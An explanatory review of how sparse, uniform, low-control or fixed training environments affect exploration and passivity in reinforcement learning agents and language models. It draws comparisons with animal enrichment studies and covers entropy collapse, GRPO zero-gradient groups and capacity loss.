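# What impoverished training environments do to agent motivation and exploration

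## What counts as an impoverished environment, and how exploration is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. What it learns depends on both the algorithm and the training environment. In an impoverished environment, rewards may be rare or absent, every view may look like the last one, actions may change nothing, or each attempt may replay the same scene. A program trained there may stop acting usefully, fixate on meaningless novelty, or do neither. The question is which combinations of environmental features and learning objectives lead to each result.

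Biologists and psychologists have studied a related question in animals under restricted rearing (less stimulation, space or company than the species normally has) and in adult volunteers under sensory deprivation, usually for hours or days. In both kinds of study, "impoverished" and "exploration" have several different meanings.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the standard terms. The agent is the program, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the contents of the squares in front of it. It then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state to a terminal state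 or a time limit.

The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The same reward 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01, even to an agent that knows where it is.

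Reward that comes from the task is extrinsic. An agent can also compute an intrinsic reward from its own experience, for example from how surprised it was. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), write the combination in its usual form:

r_total = r_ext + β·r_int

Here β sets the weight of the intrinsic part. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas note in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) that either part can have a weight of zero, so an agent can run on intrinsic reward alone. If the environment provides no extrinsic reward, r_ext is always 0, so every positive β ranks behaviours in the same order and the intrinsic reward is the whole objective, whether or not the designer intended this.

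Researchers sort intrinsic rewards in various ways. Four families matter here:

- Prediction error pays for observations that the agent forecast badly.
- Visit counts pay for states that the agent has seldom visited.
- Learning progress pays for improvement in the agent's forecasts.
- Control pays for states in which the agent's actions make a difference to what happens next.

### Four ways to be poor

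One example environment is a ten-by-ten grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a door. The agent can step in four directions, push blocks and open the door, and it sees only a few squares ahead. In the rich version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in the far room and a small reward for each of a dozen coins. The rooms contain coloured floor tiles and assorted objects. Blocks slide when the agent pushes them, and a generator creates a new layout for every episode. Four separate changes to this grid produce the four kinds of impoverished environment.

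Without the coins, the grid is poor in reward. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls reward dense when it follows almost every action and sparse when it follows only a long sequence of specific ones. Its example of sparse reward is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches a room's exit. MiniGrid, a widely used family of gridworlds, is sparse by design. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and an episode that ends any other way gives zero. An agent that reaches the goal in half the allowed steps therefore receives 0.55, while an agent that stops one square short receives zero, as it would if it had never moved.

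A grid with only grey tiles and no objects is poor in variety, so different places look the same. Kayal and colleagues included a large empty MiniGrid room in their experiments partly because an agent that counts observations cannot tell one patch of bare floor from another. Its count of "visits" therefore no longer tracks where it has been.

The grid becomes poor in control if its blocks are fixed in place and its door opens on a timer. Plenty still happens, but the agent can change only its own position. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues built a harsher case in *SUN* (2026), a room where each square permits only one move and every other action leaves the agent where it is. Poverty of control is easy to overlook because the world can look busy. For example, a screen of static on the wall (the "noisy TV" of the curiosity literature) adds endless variety without giving the agent any more control.

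The last edit fixes the layout, so every episode uses the same map. Unlike the others, it tends to make training easier. *RIDE* (2020), a paper on exploration in randomly generated mazes, describes several standard methods that solved a hard maze once it stayed the same in every episode. But *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), by Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, cites several studies in which agents trained in a single fixed environment did badly after even minor changes to it.

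Another experiment by Henaff and colleagues shows why a description of an impoverished environment has to include the agent's objective. Agents crossed a series of rooms with lava walls, and the only extrinsic reward lay at the end. Agents given a bonus for places rarely visited over the whole of training scored 0.99 with one map, 0.23 with five maps, and 0.00 when no map ever repeated. Agents given a bonus for places not yet visited in the current episode scored 0.83, 0.98 and 0.87 in the same conditions. Extrinsic reward was equally sparse throughout, but variation between episodes made the first bonus ineffective, while the second worked about as well as before.

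Real test environments are rarely poor in only one respect. The empty room that Kayal and colleagues used has sparse reward, almost nothing to look at, and the same start and goal every time, so a failure there can't be attributed to any one of the three. Animal housing combines even more differences. *Effects of Early and Current Environmental Enrichment on Behavior and Growth* (Luo, Reimert and colleagues, 2020) compared barren pens of 5.6 square metres with enriched pens twice that size, which also had straw, sawdust, peat and a changing set of toys. The pigs in the enriched pens had more to look at, more they could alter, and more change from day to day.

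### Poor now, or poor before

"Agents in impoverished environments explore less" can mean that agents explore less while they are in a poor environment, or that they explore less somewhere else after a poor environment has shaped them. There is no reason to expect the two effects to agree, and most of the confusion in both literatures comes from mixing them up.

In the pig experiment, current and early housing had opposite effects on exploration. Half of the 192 pigs changed housing at about seven weeks of age and half stayed in the kind of pen they had known from birth, which gave four groups. Observers then recorded behaviour in the home pens on five days, up to about 18 weeks of age. Pigs currently in enriched pens spent 16.6% of the time exploring, compared with 7.7% for pigs currently in barren ones. But pigs that had started life in barren pens explored more than those that had started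 in enriched pens, at 13.1% of the time compared with 11.2%. Current barren housing also increased inactivity, while early barren housing reduced it.

If Luo and colleagues had compared only the always-barren pigs with the always-enriched ones, they would have seen a single gap of about seven percentage points (assuming the two effects simply add) and could not have told that the effect of past housing opposed that of current housing. The large effect of current housing also partly reflects how much there was to explore. Pigs without straw cannot root in it, and pigs in barren pens spent more of their time exploring the walls, floor and fittings, roughly 7 to 8% against 2% in enriched pens. Comparing motivation requires testing both groups with the same objects in the same place.

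The same ambiguity exists in machine learning, though it is less visible. An agent is usually trained and scored in the same environment, so its learning curve combines the effects of its current environment with those of its earlier training. Suppose an agent is circling in a corner after ten million steps. There may be no reward within reach for doing anything else, or its earlier training may have left it with a policy or network that would make it circle in a corner anywhere. Two comparisons separate these possibilities: testing the same agent in a richer world with its learning switched off, and testing an agent with a different history in the poor one.

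*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that trained in altered worlds, for example with more helpful starting states or dynamics, and then performed better in the original world without that help. How hard an environment is to act in is therefore a separate property from how much an agent learns there.

### Passivity and degenerate novelty-seeking as things one can observe

Passivity means acting little, or not responding to what could be investigated, and the two need separate observations. For the first, Luo and colleagues scored a pig as inactive when it was lying down, eyes open or closed, and doing nothing else on their list of behaviors. Inactivity is harder to measure in artificial agents because many of them must output an action at every step. A gridworld agent that turns on the spot or walks into a wall for an entire episode is effectively passive even though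 it keeps acting, so a better measure is whether its actions change its state.

To measure exploration, an experimenter has to give the animal or agent something to explore. The experimenter can place a new object within reach and see whether the animal or agent goes to it.

An animal can be inactive without having lost interest in its surroundings. *Doing nothing and what it looks like*, a study of fattening cattle, points out that inactivity can accompany relaxation or satisfaction after a meal as well as boredom-like and depression-like states. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (2012), Meagher and Mason found that mink that spent more time lying awake investigated stimuli more on some measures. They use this kind of response to distinguish boredom, apathy and anhedonia, whereas idle time alone would have made those mink look apathetic.

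Degenerate novelty-seeking is the persistent pursuit of stimuli that are new or unpredictable but yield neither knowledge nor reward. An agent that stares at a flickering screen early in training may not meet this definition, since it has not yet had the chance to learn that the flicker has no pattern. The diagnosis requires a record over time showing that the agent keeps returning to the source, its predictions do not improve, it receives no extrinsic reward, and nothing it learns there helps elsewhere. Measuring time spent at the screen tests only the first of these conditions. The knowledge condition is much harder to check in animals, because no one can directly read a rat's prediction error, so claims about degenerate novelty-seeking in animals deserve more suspicion than claims about it in agents.

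### What each measure can miss

State coverage is the fraction of possible states that the agent has visited at least once. Kayal and colleagues compute it for grid positions, and separately count the distinct observations the agent encounters during training. Coverage counts one visit the same as a thousand. In the gridworlds that Yang and colleagues used, every method reached full coverage, yet some methods spent most of their time clustered in small areas. They therefore also measured the entropy of visits, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over states. Entropy can be misleading too. On a task with a swinging pendulum, the entropy of their own method fell during training because the agent could reach rare positions only by swinging repeatedly through common ones.

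Coverage of observations has a worse problem here. Each frame of static is unique, so an agent that stayed in front of a noisy screen would keep accumulating new observations. In continuous spaces, the researcher must also choose how to divide the space before counting. *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (2020) shows that bin counts and two other published metrics give misleading results on simple, made-up distributions of states.

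High coverage doesn't guarantee useful exploration either. In the comparison by Kayal and colleagues, a method that rewards an agent for acquiring easily distinguishable skills had the highest coverage in three of four environments but generally the worst return of the intrinsic rewards tested.

Action entropy, H = −Σ p(a)·log p(a) summed over the available actions, measures how random the agent's choices are. It is 0 when the policy always picks the same action, and log 7, about 1.95, when seven actions are equally likely. It does not measure exploration, though researchers often use it that way. Across the environments of Yang and colleagues, an agent acting uniformly at random, which has the highest possible action entropy, had an average coverage of 0.402 over training, against 0.860 for the best method, because random steps mostly undo one another. Kayal and colleagues found that agents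 rewarded for high action entropy became confined to one part of the map. Their count-based agents had the most even coverage of all, although the action entropy of those agents fell quickly as they learned. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) explicitly treats policy randomness and exploration of the state space as separate claims, and reports that a direct check of the entropy of visited states showed no consistent gain over a standard method.

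Low action entropy is therefore weak evidence of passivity. A policy that sweeps every room in a fixed order has an entropy of zero.

Time near an object is the usual measure for animals and is easy to apply to agents, but its definition varies. In *Behavioral trajectories of aging prairie voles (Microtus ochrogaster)*, "near" means within one body length, facing any direction, while "investigating" requires the nose to be within a centimetre, so a vole dozing beside the object counts as near it but not as investigating it. Meagher and Mason recorded contact and orientation separately, and excluded trials in which a mink looked at the stimulus and then slept for more than three minutes.

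Latency to approach is the time before the first approach or contact, and its main confound is fear. *Mixed-strain housing for female C57BL/6, DBA/2, and BALB/c mice* notes that researchers typically read a long latency as anxiety or wariness of new things, so a slow animal may be interested but frightened. Meagher and Mason therefore also measured orientation, because a fearful mink should be slow to touch an object but should keep looking at it. In both the mouse and the mink experiments, an animal that never made contact received the maximum latency of 300 seconds, so the measure does not separate very slow animals from unresponsive ones.

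The nearest equivalent for an agent is the number of steps before it first finds the reward. This number can depend on luck, though not on fear. Kayal and colleagues also record the second and third discoveries, which show whether the agent has learned to return to the reward.

These measures can support different conclusions about exploration within a single experiment. In *Enrichment in the Sucker and Weaner Phase Altered the Performance of Pigs*, pigs lived in a barren or enriched pen before weaning and a barren or enriched pen after it, then met a new object in a test arena. Enrichment before weaning raised the number of floor lines the pigs crossed from 13.5 to 18.7. Barren housing after weaning raised the number of times they investigated the object from 4.4 to 6.1. Neither affected how long they took to reach it.

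## How sparse reward makes an agent passive

An agent with no intrinsic reward learns only from the reward its task provides. If that reward is rare, the agent may have nothing to learn from, it may learn that the penalties for acting outweigh the rewards, or its choices may become so predictable that it never finds the reward. All three problems leave the agent without reward, but they have different remedies.

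### No reward, no learning signal

In a task of 20 steps with two actions at each, where any wrong action sends the agent back to the start, an agent that picks actions at random succeeds once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million. The average attempt lasts about two steps, so a success takes about 2.1 million steps. Adding ten steps to the sequence would multiply that number by about a thousand.

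Until that first success, standard algorithms have nothing to work with. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, change its parameters θ in proportion to

Σ_t A_t · ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient term is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage A_t is how much better the return was than the agent had estimated. If every return is 0 and the estimate is 0, every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. Methods that learn a value for each action have the same problem, because they move each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, and both are 0.

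An agent in this position keeps the policy it started with, which is usually close to random. It still moves, and is passive only in the sense that its actions achieve nothing.

In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) trained a standard agent on a MiniGrid task where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end. The agent failed to learn, even with 896 steps per episode. A novelty bonus helped unreliably. Of three runs, one reached average rewards above 0.6, one reached 0.2 to 0.4, and one stayed near zero, so a single run is weak evidence about a method when reward is this rare.

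A neural network agent's behavior can change even without reward, because a new network's value estimates are not exactly 0. *The problem with DDPG* (2019) examines this in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as how hard to press a pedal. One network, the actor, chooses the action, and another, the critic, estimates its value. Training shifts the actor toward actions the critic rates higher. Before the agent has found any reward, these updates can push the actor into a poor policy, where it stays.

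An agent may stay passive even after it finds the reward. If the only reward comes at the end, an action's value depends on how many steps remain to the goal. Because that is a whole number, a slightly different action usually leaves it unchanged, so the value has no slope for the actor to follow. Long training without reward can also damage a network's ability to learn later, which the next section covers.

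### When standing still pays best

An agent that is penalized for moving learns to stay still before it has found any reward. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and a goal ten moves away gives a reward of 1. An agent that moves at random on half the steps reaches the goal in 2% of episodes. On average it loses 0.50 in penalties and gains 0.02 in reward, for a return of −0.48 (ignoring discounting and the moves saved by an early success). An agent that stays still gets a return of 0. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal, for a return of 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90.

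Moving beats staying still only if the expected reward exceeds the cost. With a reward R, a cost c per move and m moves, the break-even probability of success is

p* = c·m / R = 0.01 × 50 / 1 = 0.50

The break-even probability, p*, is 25 times the agent's actual chance of reaching the goal. The penalty would have to fall to 0.0004 per move before random movement broke even. For an agent that walks ten moves in a straight line and then stops, p* is only 0.10, but an agent that has never seen the goal has no reason to choose that line over any other. The agent's return rises steadily as it moves less, because twenty random moves incur a penalty of 0.20 and ten incur only 0.10.

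A lucky success can keep the agent from becoming passive, because it brings a return far above the usual one and makes the moves that led to it more likely. This depends on whether such successes come soon enough to outweigh the steady pressure to slow down. With a 2% chance of success per episode, there is about an even chance that the first 34 episodes contain no success, and the odds worsen as the agent moves less.

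*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) studies exploration in Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Reaching the top earns 100, and each step subtracts 0.1·a², where the acceleration a lies between −1 and 1. Full throttle for a 1,000-step episode therefore brings a penalty of 100, equal to the reward for reaching the top. Until the car first reaches the top, leaving the engine off gives the smallest penalty.

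In 1,000 runs of each algorithm, DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps 22% of the time when it explored by adding noise to its actions, and 42% of the time when it added noise to the actor network's parameters. A search method that ignored the reward and tried to produce varied behaviour reached the goal in every run, in under 3,900 steps on average. It often succeeded in its opening phase, when its policies were essentially random. Learning from the reward made the agent worse at finding the goal than random search was. The penalty may not explain the whole gap, though, because the search method also kept one policy for a whole episode, which can produce more sustained pushes than noisy actions do.

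The Atari game *Pitfall!* has a similar structure. The player runs through a jungle collecting rare treasures and often incurs penalties along the way. Treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points and penalties can be as small as 1 point, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), but penalties are so much more frequent that random play loses more points than it gains. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that many simpler agents learned to stay put in both *Pitfall!* and *Tennis*.

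Researchers often make this worse by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. A treasure then offsets a single one-point penalty instead of at least 2,000, which raises the break-even probability by the same factor. The agent in *Never Give Up* (2020), which had an intrinsic reward for novelty, was apparently the first to get a non-zero score without human demonstrations, hand-crafted features or manipulation of the game's state.

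### A small penalty on exploring

Games like these differ in too many ways to show that the penalty itself makes agents stay still. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the reward. In their main task, MysteryPath, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and stepping off the path sends it back to the start. The path changes only between episodes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember what it has found. Episodes last at most 128 steps.

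The agents used one of five kinds of memory network, or no memory as a control. Each trained for 20 million steps, with ten runs per combination. In the sparse condition, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. In the penalty condition, it also lost 1/128 for each step off the path. Some agents had no exploration bonus, and others had one of two bonuses that reward novelty within the current episode. E3B gives a graded bonus at every step, while NovelD gives one only on first visits. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training.

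| Network | Sparse, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every network scored zero. The agents had learned not to fall, so the median number of falls per episode dropped to 0 and episodes ran to the full 128 steps. Their action entropy stayed high because they were moving at random among squares that carried no penalty.

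Only an agent that already knows the path can avoid every fall, so Malegaonkar and colleagues' claim that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged holds only for such an agent. An agent that has to discover the path will fall sometimes, but exploring was still worthwhile. In the runs where they counted falls, GatedDeltaNet with E3B fell 7.0 times per episode and succeeded 63% of the time, for a return of about 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58. Even GRU, with 14.0 falls and 22% success, had a higher return than the frozen agents, at about 0.11.

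It is less clear how the bonuses helped the agents recover. Over training, E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with either. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to be larger than the penalty. But NovelD concentrates its bonus on first visits, so it could still outweigh the penalty when the agent steps onto a new square.

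They also report that the penalised agents without a bonus never reached the goal, whereas agents with a bonus did so within the first few thousand steps. Their settings collect 8,192 steps before the first policy update. Oddly, 11 of the 12 first successes they list came before that update, when a bonus could not yet have changed the agents' behaviour. The claim that the agents froze because they had never seen the goal depends on this result, but the freeze itself does not, since it appears in every network.

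A tiny reward for re-entering familiar squares did almost as much damage. When agents earned 0.1/128 for doing this, success without a bonus fell to between 1% and 7%, even though the most they could earn that way was worth about 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

The penalty did not stop agents from moving in a second task, where they had to look at an object, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. Each move carried a penalty of 1/845. The main text attributes the difference to the lack of a safe, penalty-free state, but the appendix describes an action that carries no penalty. The break-even formula offers a simpler explanation. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses is right half the time, while the penalty for 100 moves is only 0.12.

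### Losing randomness before finding the reward

An agent that starts out random can also stop being random too soon. Researchers call this entropy collapse: action entropy falls sharply early in training, and the agent then hardly ever tries anything else. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an approximate rule for the change in entropy H after an update:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov[log π(a|s), A(s,a)]

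Here η sets the size of the update, and Cov is the covariance. If the actions the policy already favours also have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises when unlikely actions turn out better than expected. If every advantage is 0, the covariance is also 0 and entropy doesn't change.

By this rule, collapse happens only when something favours the narrower behaviour, such as a small reward near the start, a penalty or an error in the agent's estimates. A complete absence of reward doesn't cause it. The damage can be large. Suppose learning to collect an easier reward leaves an agent choosing the wrong action 90% of the time at just five steps of the 20-step sequence. Its chance of completing the sequence drops from one in a million to one in 3.3 billion.

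The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which adds α·H to the objective, where H is the entropy of the policy, so that the agent gives up some reward to stay random. In the example with a penalty of 0.01 per move, an agent that has found no goal and chooses only between moving and staying will then move on a fraction 1/(1 + e^(0.01/α)) of steps. With α = 0.01 that is 27%, and with α = 0.001 it is about one step in 22,000. A larger α keeps the agent moving, but also makes it wander after it has found the goal.

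An entropy bonus also rewards random movement as much in familiar places as in new ones. Malegaonkar and colleagues included one in every run, and their penalised agents still froze. The bonus is therefore a poor remedy for an agent that stays in a safe area to avoid penalties.

### Language models on pass-or-fail tasks

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems with answers that a program can check. The model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), an episode is a complete answer, and the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares them. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system built on GRPO, gives the advantage of answer i as

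A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 92% of the time (0.99^8), and those groups give no gradient from the reward. Groups of 64 would reduce that figure to 53% but would require eight times as many attempts.

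Such groups are common on real problem sets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applied this arithmetic to the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using measured success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. It found that 44% of problems would give no gradient with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. Those figures include problems that the model always solves. The model may still change a little, because many versions of GRPO penalize drifting from a reference model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that this penalty remains when the advantages vanish.

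*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that these failures hold a model back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

One remedy is to skip these groups. The DAPO system keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. Adding this step raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change tested. Skipping groups makes better use of computing time, but the model learns nothing about the skipped problems.

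*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so that a group with no correct answers pushes the model away from every answer in it. On average, this raises the chance of at least one success per group. But the average update is proportional to the gradient of the success probability, which shrinks to zero as that probability does. The method should therefore help most with problems the model already solves occasionally.

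Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when a model never succeeds. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to find a route through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. A standard GRPO variant scored zero, and so did three methods that add credit for intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. All four worked on a smaller graph (three branches of three nodes), where the model started with about 20% success. Two of the methods value an intermediate step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, so when no attempt succeeds, every step gets a value of zero.

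Changing the algorithm had not worked, but when half the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned the ten-by-ten graphs as well. Other easy problems did not help. After training that included two-branch graphs, the model often checked only two branches before answering. When the easy graphs had paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking on the harder graphs. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, but it suggests that easier problems help only if they require the same skill as the hard ones.

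*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) makes hard problems easier by giving the model the start of a reference solution and adjusting how much it gives until the model succeeds at a target rate. This let the model learn from a substantial fraction of the problems that had been too hard to learn from before.

### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model that does receive rewards can still narrow too quickly. Cui, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with three algorithms and no measures to protect entropy. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains, as a June 2025 summary of the work reports. The relationship between performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

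R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a. On this account, a model trades its randomness for performance and stops improving when it runs out.

The answers also become less varied. The DAPO paper reports that some groups of sampled answers in early training runs were nearly identical. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

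In the same work, performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between performance and entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings about whether entropy directly affects performance at all. The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted describes what happens when nobody intervenes, and it doesn't show that every gain has to reduce entropy.

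Simple ways of adding randomness have had limited success. Sampling answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delays collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). A standard entropy bonus is hard to use because a language model has a huge number of possible tokens at each step, and most would be nonsense. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore applies the bonus selectively. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives some reason to expect this to work, since it found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however".

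Other remedies change the size of the updates. GRPO normally limits how far one update can move a token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit is 1.08. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% so that the probability of rare tokens can rise faster. Adding this change slowed the loss of entropy, and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that the higher limit helped preserve entropy during prolonged training.

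Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance in the entropy rule. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports an average improvement over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. *UloRL* (2025) stops training on tokens the model already predicts with high confidence when they appear in correct answers, and entropy rose in all three models tested.

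*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training runs in which preserving entropy was not enough by itself. In a run without the covariance method, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated. Another run used the method and did well at first, but its answers later became drastically shorter.

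## How sparse reward can damage an agent's ability to learn

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) argue in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that goes a long time without reward can become worse than a new agent at learning from a reward when it finds one. A network that trains on one set of targets after another can lose its ability to fit new ones. They call this capacity loss and find it most harmful when reward is sparse. Later work mostly uses the term plasticity loss for a network's declining ability to learn from new data.

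When an agent learns values, its targets change even in a fixed environment, because each target includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, which changes as the agent learns.

### Two measures of capacity

Target-fitting capacity is the direct measure. The experimenter copies the agent's network partway through training, gives the copy an unrelated function f to predict, trains it for a fixed number of steps, and records the remaining error:

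C = E_f E_x [(g_θ′(x) − f(x))²]

g_θ′(x) is the prediction for observation x after the extra training. C is an error, so a higher C means lower capacity. The new targets come from a randomly initialized network and are unrelated to the agent's task. If they came from the task, a network that could output only zero would appear to have high capacity wherever reward was absent.

Feature rank takes less computation to measure. A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer combines into value estimates. To find the feature rank, the experimenter puts the features of n states in the rows of a matrix Φ and counts the singular values of Φ/√n above a threshold ε (0.01 in the Atari experiments). Each singular value measures how strongly the features vary along one independent direction.

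The table gives an example with four states, A to D, and two features.

| Features of A, B, C, D | Singular values of Φ/√4 | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.01), (0, 0.01) | 0.71, 0.007 | 1 |
| (0.01, 0), (0.01, 0), (0, 0.01), (0, 0.01) | 0.007, 0.007 | 0 |

Suppose the agent finds a reward in state C. With the features in the top row, it can raise its estimate for C by changing one weight, without affecting A or B. When that feature has shrunk to 0.01, a step of plain gradient descent changes the weight by a hundredth as much, and the weight has a hundredth of its former effect on the estimate, so the estimate moves 10,000 times more slowly. In the bottom row, every state's estimate moves this slowly. An older version of the measure divides by the largest singular value, which would give the top and bottom rows the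 same score, so Lyle, Rowland and Dabney left out the division.

### Why predicting zero can erase features

If an agent never finds a reward, the correct value estimate is zero everywhere. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney analyse a simplified network in which a very large number of output heads, with fixed random weights, share one set of features. Without reward, the features follow

Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ_0

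where P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. The features shrink to zero in every state, and the differences between states disappear first. A pattern across states that corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of P decays at the rate 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.99, the part that all states share (λ = 1) decays at a rate of 0.01, while a pattern with λ = 0.5 decays at 0.505. At t = 10, about 90% of the shared part remains but less than 1% of the other pattern.

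Real networks have more ways to output zero. With a single head, the final weights can shrink instead, or the features can change along one direction and stay varied along the rest. These options are more limited with many heads. The usual hidden unit, the ReLU, can also stop learning. It outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so if its input becomes negative in every state, its gradient is zero too.

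Training a network to output zero doesn't always cause collapse. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers pre-trained a reward model, the network that estimates rewards, to output zero. Its weights did not go to zero, and it avoided the poor performance of a model whose weights all started at zero.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pong

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney compared *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reward is sparse, with *Pong*, where every point brings a reward or a penalty. They trained three kinds of agent three times each on both games. The first was Double DQN, a standard value-learning agent. The second was QR-DQN, which has many output heads because it predicts many points of the distribution of returns. The third was a Double DQN that also had to predict arbitrary signals unrelated to the reward.

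Feature rank was higher in *Pong*. It fell consistently only when reward was sparse, and it fell most sharply in QR-DQN, as the analysis of many heads predicts. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the extra prediction task kept a higher rank and scored better. This suggests that an agent needs varied prediction targets to maintain its features, and that reward is only one possible source of them. However, the extra task could slow learning in complex games with dense reward.

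Target-fitting capacity declined modestly in most of the games tested, including ones with dense reward. The difference in feature rank between sparse and dense reward is also less clear than the main comparison suggests. When Lyle, Rowland and Dabney measured Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines several improvements to DQN, on 57 Atari games, its feature rank fell after the first 10 million frames in most of them. Some loss of capacity therefore seems to be a general risk of this kind of training, with sparse reward adding the risk of complete collapse.

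One experiment made the rewards in *Pong* sparser by removing the penalty for losing a point. In one run, the agent's features collapsed and it began to learn only after its feature rank had recovered, which shows that a collapse can reverse. The researchers took this as evidence that learning requires a sufficiently high rank. But this is only one run, and the first few rewards may have restored the rank, rather than the restored rank allowing the agent to learn.

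In games where Rainbow scored below humans, low-rank agents mostly got less than half the average human score, and high-rank agents tended to do better. This correlation has the same problem, because agents that score more also have more reward to predict, which may itself raise their rank. A high rank was also not enough for a high score, since an agent must still find rewards and work out which actions led to them.

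### Keeping the original features

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney's remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), attaches k extra output heads to the features and penalizes them for drifting from what they computed before training:

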